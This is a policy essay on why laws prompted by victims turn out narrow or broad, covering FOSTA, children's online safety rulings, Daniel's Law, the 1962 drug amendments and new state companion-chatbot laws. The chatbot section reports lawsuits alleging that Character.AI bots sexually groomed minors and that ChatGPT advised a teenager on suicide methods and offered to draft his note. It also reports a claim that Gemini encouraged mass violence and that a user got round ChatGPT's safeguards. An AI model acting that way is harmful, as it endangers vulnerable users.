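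A law can also change behaviour without any prosecutions. Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days of the Senate vote on FOSTA, saying it could not take the legal risk. Most of those advertisements had nothing to do with trafficking. A federal appeals court upheld FOSTA in 2023 by reading its criminal provision narrowly, but by then some sites had been closed for five years. Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act fear that it will make platforms similarly overcautious.

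### Children's safety laws and the First Amendment

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 took its main ideas from a British code on children's data. Before offering a new feature that children were likely to use, a company would have had to assess whether the feature could expose them to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. The company would also have had to estimate users' ages or give everyone the privacy protections meant for children.

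NetChoice, the technology companies' trade group, sued, and in September 2023 a federal judge blocked the whole Act before it took effect. In August 2024 an appeals court agreed that the Act's risk assessments probably violated the First Amendment, because they required companies to give an opinion on which material might harm children and then act on it, in effect censoring for the state. The court sent the rest of the Act back for closer review, and in March 2025 the judge blocked the whole Act again. Britain's Online Safety Act requires similar assessments of harmful content.

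California had more success in court with a law that focused more on design. In September 2025 the same appeals court left most of the state's 2024 law on "addictive feeds" in place and blocked only a rule about hiding the number of likes on a post. The different outcomes support Senator Blumenthal's argument that KOSA can survive as a design rule, but they offer less support for its provisions on eating disorders and suicide.

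#### What *Paxton* changed

Many other states chose age checks or parental consent instead. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law meant to keep online pornography from children, and the law never took effect. Lower courts relied on that decision for two decades.

In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to such material, that a state may therefore require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny and requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

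That reasoning does not transfer neatly to social media, because minors have a right to see most of what is there. But the results changed. Judges had blocked laws in Ohio, Florida and Georgia before *Paxton*, and in 2026 appeals courts let all three states enforce them:

- Ohio requires parental consent for under-16s. ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) reported the ruling in June.
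- Florida bars under-14s from having accounts on some platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The appeals court reversed the order blocking the law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.
- Georgia requires age checks and parental consent for under-16s. The same court ruled for the state on 15 October, finding that NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*.

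Mike Masnick, who writes for Techdirt and opposes these laws, sees the Ohio ruling as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. *Paxton* is probably not the only cause of the ruling. In 2024 the Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge an entire law at once, by requiring challengers to show how the law would work across the full range of companies and services it covers.

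NetChoice has kept winning elsewhere. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026). In June another judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rule but kept a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). In late August an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block a Tennessee law requiring parental consent for under-18s (MediaPost, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*, 2026).

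Most of these rulings are preliminary. They decide whether a state can enforce its law while the case continues, and the final ruling could still go the other way. For now, an American legislature may have a better chance of defending an age limit than a duty to protect children from harmful content, even though an age limit blocks children from far more speech.

### Megan's Law and AMBER Alerts

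Studies of older laws named after victims have mostly found disappointing results. Fanarraga cites a 2005 review by Welchans that found no evidence that Megan's Law reduces repeat sexual assaults. Kristen Zgoba and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2008 about New Jersey, where Megan Kanka had lived.

In 2011, J.J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff studied two parts of such laws separately. Registering offenders with the police seemed to reduce reoffending. Publishing their details, which Megan's parents had campaigned for, seemed to increase reoffending among registered offenders, perhaps because publicity made them lose jobs and homes, though the threat of publicity may have deterred some first offences.

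AMBER Alerts, which broadcast details of abducted children, are named after Amber Hagerman, a nine-year-old murdered in Texas in 1996. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children credits them with helping to recover more than 1,200 children. The criminologist Timothy Griffin and colleagues examined hundreds of alerts and found that most of the children the alerts helped had been with a parent or someone else they knew, and did not seem to be in mortal danger. In a study of abducted children who were murdered, about three quarters died within three hours, often too soon for an alert to help. Griffin and Monica Miller coined the phrase "crime control theater" to describe the system. But these murders are so rare that even a useful alert system might not measurably reduce deaths.

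Some laws named after victims have done better. Fanarraga describes a study that linked the Brady Act's background checks and waiting periods for handguns to fewer gun suicides among people aged 55 and over, but not to fewer murders.

These laws show that a popular measure can last for decades without good evidence that it achieves its main purpose. They are a poor guide to whether a particular technology rule will work, because the mechanisms differ. Megan's Law depends on neighbours using a warning well, while a duty to delete an image depends on a company removing it, and the victim can check whether it has gone. Breach notification is a closer match because it also relies on people acting on a warning, and its measured effect on identity theft was small too.

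### Does emotion cause bad drafting?

Fraser blamed the Cyber-safety Act's faults on haste in the "emotional aftermath" of Parsons's death and on a government that wanted to look active before an election. The dates support the claim of haste. Grief may also have discouraged objections, since every party in Nova Scotia backed the bill.

To show that emotional support makes laws worse, however, we would need to know how often other laws on online speech fail. That is a fairer comparison than the failure rate for all laws, because most laws never face a court challenge. Many online speech laws that had no victim's story behind them also failed. Within 18 months, the Supreme Court struck down much of Congress's 1996 ban on indecent material online. Courts also blocked Florida's 2021 law on how platforms moderate posts, which grew out of politicians' complaints about bias. California's design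 code owed more to legislators and professional campaigners than to bereaved families.

Victims also campaigned for the laws against sharing intimate images without consent, which the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota upheld. Those laws covered a small, recognisable class of material, and lawyers who expected a free-speech challenge had worked on the wording. In this small sample, a law's subject and the care taken in drafting it seem to be better predictors of whether it survives in court than the emotion behind it.

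Nova Scotia's second attempt also moved quickly, although no recent death prompted it. CHAT News Today's *Nova Scotia's new cyberbullying legislation 'too cautious,' expert says* reports that in 2017 the governing party sent the bill through committee unchanged, after suggesting that it would wait until spring. Legal experts had warned that victims would find the law expensive and hard to use. Only Wayne MacKay, the law professor who had chaired the 2012 task force, appeared before the committee that day.

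## Why some victim-led rules are narrow and others broad

Nova Scotia responded to one girl's death with a law covering almost any hurtful electronic message. Two years later, England and Wales made it an offence to share a private sexual photograph, but only if the sharer meant to cause distress. Both laws were reactions to the sharing of intimate pictures. The courts found Nova Scotia's law too broad, while the intent requirement in England and Wales left out many victims.

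At least six things could explain such differences:

- the kind of harm, since a leaked picture may need only a rule about pictures, while a harm that comes from a product's whole design may need a general duty
- who writes the text
- constitutional limits on laws that restrict speech
- how strong and well organised the opponents are
- the legislative system
- whether somebody had already written a broad proposal when the public started paying attention

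Three American cases are more useful than Britain's Online Safety Act for working out which factors make a law narrow or broad, because nearly all the factors favoured a broad law in Britain. None of the American cases involved a parliamentary system, so that can't explain why one of those laws was broader than another.

### Rebecca Schaeffer and drivers' records

In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home. He had found her address through a private detective agency, which got it from California's motor vehicle records. EPIC's *The Drivers Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* describes a woman who received a letter about "God's curses" after anti-abortion activists spotted her car near a clinic and looked up its owner in motor vehicle records. States also sold drivers' details to marketers and insurers, and TechTarget's *Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA)* attributes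 the law to complaints about those sales.

Senator Barbara Boxer and Representative Jim Moran introduced similar bills on 26 October 1993, more than four years after the murder. Legislators seem to have led the effort, as they did with the Video Privacy Protection Act, although Boxer cited Schaeffer's case to justify her bill. The organised criticism came from journalists, who use these records in their reporting. According to RCFP, a press freedom group, the Senate added Boxer's version to a large crime bill that November without a public hearing. President Clinton signed the crime bill in September 1994.

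The Driver's Privacy Protection Act bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing a driver's name, address, photograph and other personal details except for listed purposes. The exceptions cover courts, government agencies, vehicle safety, insurers and some ordinary business uses. Licensed private investigators can get the records for any permitted purpose. An investigator can no longer lawfully obtain an address for a stalker, but the department largely has to trust the investigator's stated reason.

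The Act doesn't apply to the many other places where someone can find an address. It didn't protect Amy Boyer five years later, because the broker's subcontractor got her work address by phoning her.

### Daniel's Law

In July 2020 a lawyer with a grudge against Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, found her home address online and went there to kill her. He shot and killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically wounded her husband. New Jersey enacted a law named after Daniel four months later.

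Legislators had earlier work to draw on. In 2016 the state had enacted a law protecting police officers' home addresses. Plural Policy's *A 1649* (2020) dates the bill that became Daniel's Law to 14 January 2020, six months before the murder, and LegiScan's *NJ A1649* (2020) lists it as a continuation of a bill from the previous session. After the murder, legislators amended the bill and passed it by 39 votes to 0 and 74 to 0. Court officials had also been working on the subject. In the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Assembly Bill No. 5599*, a message on a separate judicial security bill, the governor explained that a working group had begun that project in 2015.

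The campaign had unusually well-placed supporters. Salas and her husband spoke for it, as did the state's chief justice and attorney general. Senator Joe Cryan, one of the law's main sponsors, was a former sheriff who had overseen courthouse security. In the New Jersey Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Murphy Signs “Daniel’s Law”* (2020), Salas called the law a "steppingstone" to protection for federal judges across the country. Congress passed a version for federal judges in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

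The Third Circuit's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2025) describes how the state law now works:

1. A protected person tells a company in writing to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted home phone number. The protected class consists of current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, and close family who live with them.
2. The company has ten business days to comply. "Disclosing" includes keeping the details in a searchable database, even if nobody searches it.
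3. If the company misses the deadline, the person can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, or transfer the claim to somebody else.

Atlas Data Privacy has built a business on that last option. About 19,000 people subscribe to its service for sending the notices, and it sues companies that ignore them. Although the law protects a small class of people, a company that ignored a valid notice from every subscriber would owe at least $19 million.

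#### Liability without fault

The 2020 version of the law applied only where a reasonable person would expect disclosure to expose someone to harassment or harm. Legislators removed that test in 2022, when they made written notice mandatory. They also created a state office to approve requests, then dropped the approval requirement a year later.

The defendants, including the property site Zillow and the publisher Thomson Reuters, argue that the law punishes speech even when the speaker was not careless. A federal trial judge had upheld the law by reading a negligence requirement into it, partly because a company might otherwise owe damages after a natural disaster made it miss the deadline. In August 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* (2026). The legislature had required "willful or reckless" conduct for punitive damages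 but had set no fault requirement for ordinary damages, and the court presumed that this difference was intentional.

In September, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, was still considering whether the law violates the First Amendment. Experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* expect it to be struck down. Insider NJ's *Sen. Johnson Introduces ‘Protect Daniel’s Law Act’* describes an attempt to save the law by reversing several of the 2023 amendments, which, according to the announcement, led to hundreds of lawsuits.

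### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

A German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries recommended it for morning sickness. If a woman took it during a few weeks of early pregnancy, it could stop her baby's limbs from forming. According to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, the German doctor Widukind Lenz identified the drug as the cause in November 1961. By then thousands of affected children had been born.

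Few of thalidomide's victims were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. But according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company seeking approval had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials, and the doctors passed them on to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

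Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years when he introduced a reform bill in April 1961, before Lenz's discovery. He mainly wanted cheaper medicines, though the bill also dealt with whether they worked. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that the bill lacked support in the Senate. In July 1962, as it lost momentum, Kefauver told the press about thalidomide. Congress unanimously passed a heavily revised version that October.

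The amendments required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug was effective before selling it, and to report adverse reactions. The FDA gained powers over manufacturing standards and prescription drug advertising, and had to check the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety grounds alone.

The effectiveness rule had little to do with the harm. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative but was unsafe, and existing law had already allowed Kelsey to act on that. The new controls on drug trials matched the harm more closely. Kefauver used the scandal to pass a proposal that predated it, as did the sponsors of many named laws in Fanarraga's study.

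Families of affected children do not seem to have led the American campaign. Its public figures were Kefauver, Kelsey and Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had gone to Europe to investigate the drug. The case is therefore better evidence of how a focusing event affects a law than of how victim-led advocacy does.

### The three laws compared

| | Driver's Privacy Protection Act (1994) | Daniel's Law (2020, as amended) | Drug amendments (1962) |
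|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom does it protect?** | Anyone with a driver or vehicle record: broad | Listed justice and child-protection officials and their households: narrow | Everyone who takes medicine: broad |
| **Which harms count?** | Disclosure of details from one kind of record: narrow | Disclosure of home addresses and unlisted home numbers: narrow | Harm from unsafe, useless or badly made drugs: broad |
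| **Whom does it bind?** | State motor vehicle departments and people who obtain their records: narrow | Almost any person or business: broad | One industry: narrow |
| **Specific act or general standard?** | Specific | Specific | General |
| **Before or after harm?** | Before an attack | Before an attack, but usually after a request | Before sale |
| **From harm to first bill** | Just over 4 years | Bill came first | Bill came first |
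| **From first bill to law** | 11 months | At least 10 months | 18 months |

### Which explanations survive

Schaeffer's killer and Anderl's both found a home address and went to it. Congress responded to Schaeffer's murder by protecting everybody's address in one set of records, whereas New Jersey responded to Anderl's by restricting almost every source of addresses, but only for a small class of people. So the kind of harm can't explain which part of a law is narrow. It can't explain the overall breadth of the drug amendments either. Thalidomide was a single substance that harmed babies in the womb, and Congress could have passed only a rule on testing drugs for use in pregnancy.

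The type of harm seems to influence whether legislators require a specific action or set a general standard. A company can delete an address, or remove an intimate image within the 48 hours that the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows. No single action will make a drug safe or an app harmless to teenagers, so laws on those subjects tend to require evidence or reasonable care. Nova Scotia is the main exception, since its first law imposed a vague general standard for a harm that began with one photograph.

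The drafter's profession is a poor predictor of how broad a law is. Lawyers wrote both the narrow model statute on intimate images and the broad British duty of care. Legislative staff wrote Kefauver's broad bill, and legislators sponsored the narrow one on drivers' records. Expert drafting may help a law survive court challenges more than it determines how much the law covers.

#### Speech, opponents and parliaments

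Congress could have extended the Driver's Privacy Protection Act to many more government records with little First Amendment risk, so free-speech limits, a popular explanation for narrow American laws, can't explain why this one is narrow. When a state withholds its own files, people who already know a driver's address can still share it. The Supreme Court upheld the Act unanimously in 2000, in a case about the powers of the states. Free-speech limits clearly did affect the Kids Online Safety Act, whose sponsors rewrote it to answer critics.

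A narrow law can also raise serious free-speech problems. In October 2026 a federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law (Smalley, 2026, *Court strikes down West Virginia law*). The court objected that the law restricted speech because of its subject and made data brokers liable in too many circumstances. Unlike New Jersey's law, West Virginia's let officials sue without first asking a company to stop. Constitutional limits seem more useful for predicting which laws survive in court than which ones pass.

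Organised opponents matter, though less in the way Wilson's theory would suggest. The drug industry was rich and well connected in 1962, but it still had to accept a broad duty to prove that its products worked. It did avoid most of Kefauver's plan to increase price competition. Data brokers likewise won exceptions in Amy Boyer's Law, and several industries kept access to drivers' records. In these cases, opponents mainly removed the parts that threatened their income, which only sometimes made the whole law narrow.

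The legislative system explains less about how broad a rule is than the contrast between Britain and the United States suggests. Congress passed the broad 1962 amendments without a single vote against them, and Parliament has passed many narrow rules, including the 2015 offence of sharing private sexual images. A government with a majority can pass a broad bill more easily, but it may not want one.

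#### What was already written

The best predictor of a rule's breadth is the bill, proposal or law that already existed when public attention arrived. Kefauver's bill covered the whole drug industry before thalidomide became a scandal, and the resulting law did too. Woods and Perrin had proposed a general duty of care before Ian Russell spoke publicly, and Britain enacted something close to it. New Jersey already had a law for police officers and a pending bill, and Daniel's Law extended the same protection to people in similar jobs. The Act on drivers' records is a partial exception because its sponsors wrote their bills after the murder, but they followed the video rental law in covering one kind of record, banning its disclosure and listing exceptions.

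California's SB 1386 only partly fits the pattern. A privacy lawyer had suggested breach notification before the Teale break-in. The final law covered nearly every industry but protected only a short list of data types.

Among the cases covered so far, the broad laws that have lasted mostly took longer to prepare. Having a proposal ready doesn't guarantee that a broad law will pass, though. The Kids Online Safety Act has been ready since 2022 and still hasn't passed. A broad law can also pass without a ready proposal. Nova Scotia's government wrote its sweeping definition in a hurry, with only a report about schools to draw on, and that law lasted less than three years.

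The existence of a regulator, rather than the text of the proposal, may explain why some rules are broader. The FDA already existed in 1962, as did Ofcom when Britain adopted its duty of care. Legislators can much more easily write "substantial evidence" or "proportionate measures" into a law when an agency can decide what the words mean. The United States had no comparable agency for personal data, so Congress and New Jersey wrote rules that a judge could apply directly. Regulators also help produce broad proposals, because their staff see the gaps in existing law. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the proposal from that of the regulator.

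The British cases have a similar problem, since Britain has both a parliamentary system and weak constitutional limits on speech laws. Canada also has a parliamentary system, but its constitutional limits are stronger. Nova Scotia's broad law passed easily before a judge struck it down. This fits the idea that parliamentary systems make broad laws easier to pass and constitutional limits determine whether they last, but it is only one case.

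### Do narrow laws lead to broad ones?

Campaigners often accept a narrow law in the hope of extending it later. American drug law is the strongest evidence for this strategy. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* describes how Congress extended it in stages. In 1906 Congress banned the sale across state lines of food and drugs with labels that misstated their ingredients or purity. In 1912 it banned false claims about what drugs could cure. In 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed 105 people, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drugs were also effective.

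Each step left an agency with more staff, experience and authority to ask for the next one. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that focusing on one harmful drug, even thalidomide, can hide this longer institutional history. If so, much of the 1962 law's breadth came from the half-century before it. The process was also slow, and two of its largest steps followed disasters.

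The privacy laws have expanded too, but mostly to cover more public officials and their families. New Jersey extended its protection from police officers to judges and prosecutors, then to their families and child-protection investigators, and more than a dozen other states now have similar laws. These laws don't help a nurse whose former partner is looking for her. Congress strengthened the Driver's Privacy Protection Act in 1999 by requiring drivers' consent before states could sell their details for marketing, but the Act still covers only motor vehicle records.

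New Jersey has since passed a much broader law on data brokers. It took effect in June 2026, and MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans Sale Of Precise Location Data* (2026) reports that it bars websites and online services from selling people's precise location and other sensitive data. Regulators have postponed its registration requirement until spring, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*. The timing alone is weak evidence that Daniel's Law helped it pass, particularly since other states have been considering similar bans.

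#### Or do they use up political will?

The opposite view is that a narrow law lets legislators say they have dealt with the problem and gives the most effective campaigners less reason to continue. Daniel's Law could have this effect, because judges, prosecutors and police officers would be formidable allies in a campaign to protect everybody's address but now have less personal reason to join one. The drug amendments may be another example. Senators had cut most of Kefauver's price reforms before thalidomide became a public scandal, and the popular safety law that followed may have reduced the pressure to revive them. Congress did not let Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices until 2022.

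Neither example proves that the narrower reform displaced the broader one. Kefauver's price reforms had already lost in the Senate before the scandal revived the rest of the bill, and New Jersey passed its data broker law even though its officials already had their own protection. California has passed many privacy laws, and its governor recently vetoed a ban on selling sensitive data. Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* quotes the governor's objection that a "categorical ban" was "a step too far", which is a complaint about the bill's breadth rather than a sign of exhausted political will. A better test would be to compare states that passed a version of Daniel's Law with similar states that didn't, and see which were quicker to protect everybody else.

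A narrow law that loses in court may also obstruct a broader one. If the Third Circuit decides that New Jersey cannot make companies pay for publishing a judge's address unless they are proven to be at fault, a law protecting everyone's address on the same terms would face the same objection. Legislators could answer it by requiring proof of negligence, as the original version of New Jersey's law in effect did.

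## Chatbot deaths and the first AI laws with named victims

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold ongoing, personal conversations with people. The first came less than seven months after a Florida mother publicly blamed a chatbot for her son's death. Bereaved parents raised the issue with legislators, although in Colorado one of them testified against the bill that became law.

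### Megan Garcia and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III killed himself in February 2024, at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters or create their own. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. His parents allege that a chatbot exploited and sexually groomed him, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Character.AI said it was heartbroken and took safety seriously, while Google said a separate company made the app.

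Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. Section 230 is harder to use as a defence here than in the social media cases because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product. Character.AI did not raise that defence in its motion to dismiss.

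Chat logs also gave these families unusually direct evidence, whereas Ian Russell had waited almost five years for an inquest to establish what his daughter had seen on Instagram. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer died. According to her mother, Cynthia Montoya, police examined Juliana's phone and found that Character.AI's bots had sent her unsolicited sexual messages. Even so, Montoya did not sue until September 2025, after a judge had let Garcia's case proceed.

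In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Garcia and Montoya were among the families who settled, so no court decided whether the companies were liable. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes a joint statement in which Character.AI and the families' law firm praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety.

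The suits probably helped change the product before California's law took effect. Character.AI added pop-ups about mental health resources, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations. Fortune (2025) reports that the company cited regulators' questions as one reason. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It hopes to sell the platform and keep it running.

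### The Raines and OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes. OpenAI acknowledged that month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its formal reply in November, it denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and got round its protections, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

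The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and discuss a suicide method in the next. This matters for legislation because the first chatbot laws rely heavily on referrals to crisis services.

On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, and a Texas mother who used the name Jane Doe testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Raine told the senators that his son had first used ChatGPT for homework. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Six weeks later Senator Josh Hawley, who had chaired the hearing, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

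No jury appears to have heard the Raines' case by early December 2026. NPR counted at least 75 suits over alleged harm from chatbots by September, and California's courts have grouped many of those against OpenAI. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. New claimants are still joining. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) describes one of them, Charbel Habib of Lebanon, who blames ChatGPT for the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias.

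Some of the newer cases concern adults. Zane Shamblin, whose parents are suing OpenAI, was 23. Jonathan Gavalas was 36, and his family's suit alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence before he killed himself. Google replied that "AI models are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself. Laws that protect only children, or only people who talk to a chatbot, would exclude some of these victims.

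### How quickly the laws came

| Law | Date signed | Time since Garcia sued |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's law on mental health chatbots | March 2025 | 5 months |
| New York's law on AI companions | May 2025 | Under 7 months |
| California's SB 243 | October 2025 | Just under 12 months |

Which law came first depends on how closely a law must fit the harm to count. Transparency Coalition's *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids* describes Utah's law mainly as a set of disclosure rules for chatbots that deal with mental health, and the state's AI office had taken up that subject before Garcia sued. New York's law fits the harm more closely, and legislators passed it quickly by putting it in the state budget.

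Of the three laws, California's SB 243 has the clearest link to a victim, though none is named after a child. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced it on 30 January 2025, about three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia campaigned for it with him. It became law eight and a half months later.

How long the law took also depends on which death is counted first. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot on an app called Chai. If his was the first publicised death, New York's law took just over two years, which is still fast compared with some other campaigns. Campaigners against image-based abuse in Florida waited about four years for a first bill, and the Kids Online Safety Act is not law nearly five years after its introduction.

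Some of the speed came from the earlier fight over social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia, had already spent years suing platforms. Parents' groups and sympathetic legislators were in place, and many politicians felt they had acted too late on social media. The first chatbot laws also required fairly little of companies.

### What California signed and what it vetoed

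The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A company that offers one must:

- tell people that it is an AI if they might reasonably take it for a human
- have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring people at risk to crisis services
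- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to an AI
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct
- report each year, from July 2027, how often it referred people to crisis services

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the law firm ZwillGen. By contrast, the Kids Online Safety Act's duty of care gives parents no right to sue.

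An earlier version of the bill included regular outside audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to the California Legislature's analysis. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, and neither provision is in the final law.

It is also unclear which chatbots the law covers. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that general-purpose systems are harder to classify, because their status depends largely on what counts as a "sustained" relationship. ChatGPT remembers past conversations and many people confide in it, so the law probably covers it, but a company could dispute that in court.

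On the five questions about breadth, SB 243 gives everyone some protection and minors more. It covers a few listed harms and one kind of product, mostly requires specific acts, and applies before harm occurs.

#### AB 1064

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or sexual exchanges. Companies would have had to establish this before children used the product, whereas SB 243 requires them to have a procedure for dangerous conversations.

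That test is hard for a language model to meet because its makers cannot list everything it might write. Newsom said the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that critics also complained that the bill would have required factually accurate responses and so made companies and regulators decide what is true.

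TechNet and other groups had run advertisements asking for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) attributes the veto to a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Lobbying and a real drafting problem may both have influenced Newsom, and the veto message doesn't show how much weight each had.

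Connecticut has since adopted a test close to the one Newsom rejected. Its law, which takes effect in 2027, forbids companies to offer a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot is capable of listed harmful interactions. If companies keep offering chatbots to teenagers in Connecticut, Newsom's prediction of a total ban will look too pessimistic.

### Twelve state laws and their exemptions

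*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for suicidal users. Ten add protections for minors, such as limits on sexual content and on manipulative ways of prolonging a conversation.

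Oregon's law bears most directly on the dispute between the Raines and OpenAI. If someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them crisis resources, the law requires "additional intervention", so even a hundred referrals would not be enough on their own. Companies must use clinical expertise to design that intervention.

The companies have influenced many of these texts. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled Oregon's but differed in three ways:

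1. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could cover products from Meta and Google.
2. They restricted lawsuits, and the strictest left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.
3. They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat someone as a minor. Arizona's rules for children, for example, applied only to account holders, so they would miss a child who used a chatbot without an account.

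Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. NPR found that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Data brokers similarly pushed for exemptions in Amy Boyer's Law.

Some of these provisions have a legitimate privacy rationale. Hawaii's bill applied its disclosure rules for minors only where a company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age. According to Transformer, Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, believes that even this wording could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users. Privacy groups make a similar objection to the Kids Online Safety Act. Exempting chatbots built into other apps is harder to justify on child safety grounds, since a child can become attached to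 those too.

Campaigners have also disagreed about whether to work with the companies. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in early 2026 to propose a California ballot measure on protections for under-18s. Critics thought the measure would prevent stricter rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. More than 70 organisations endorsed a rival model bill that would classify chatbots as products, making it easier to sue over defects.

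### Cynthia Montoya against Colorado's bill

After Juliana's death, Montoya approached Colorado legislators to help design a law that would make chatbots safer for minors. The sponsors of the resulting bill, HB 1263, also worked with technology companies. Representative Sean Camacho, one of the sponsors, said they wanted rules the companies could reasonably implement, according to KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps to protect* (2026). The Colorado Sun reported that nobody had registered to lobby against the bill as of February 2026.

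Montoya then became the bill's best-known opponent. She testified against it with Lori Schott, who blames social media for the death of her 18-year-old daughter Annalee. A campaigner who testified with them called the bill "worse than doing nothing" in slowtechrevolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*. The bill still passed its last vote by 24 to 11. Tech Oversight, itself a campaign group, says in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that Google's lobbyists wrote the bill.

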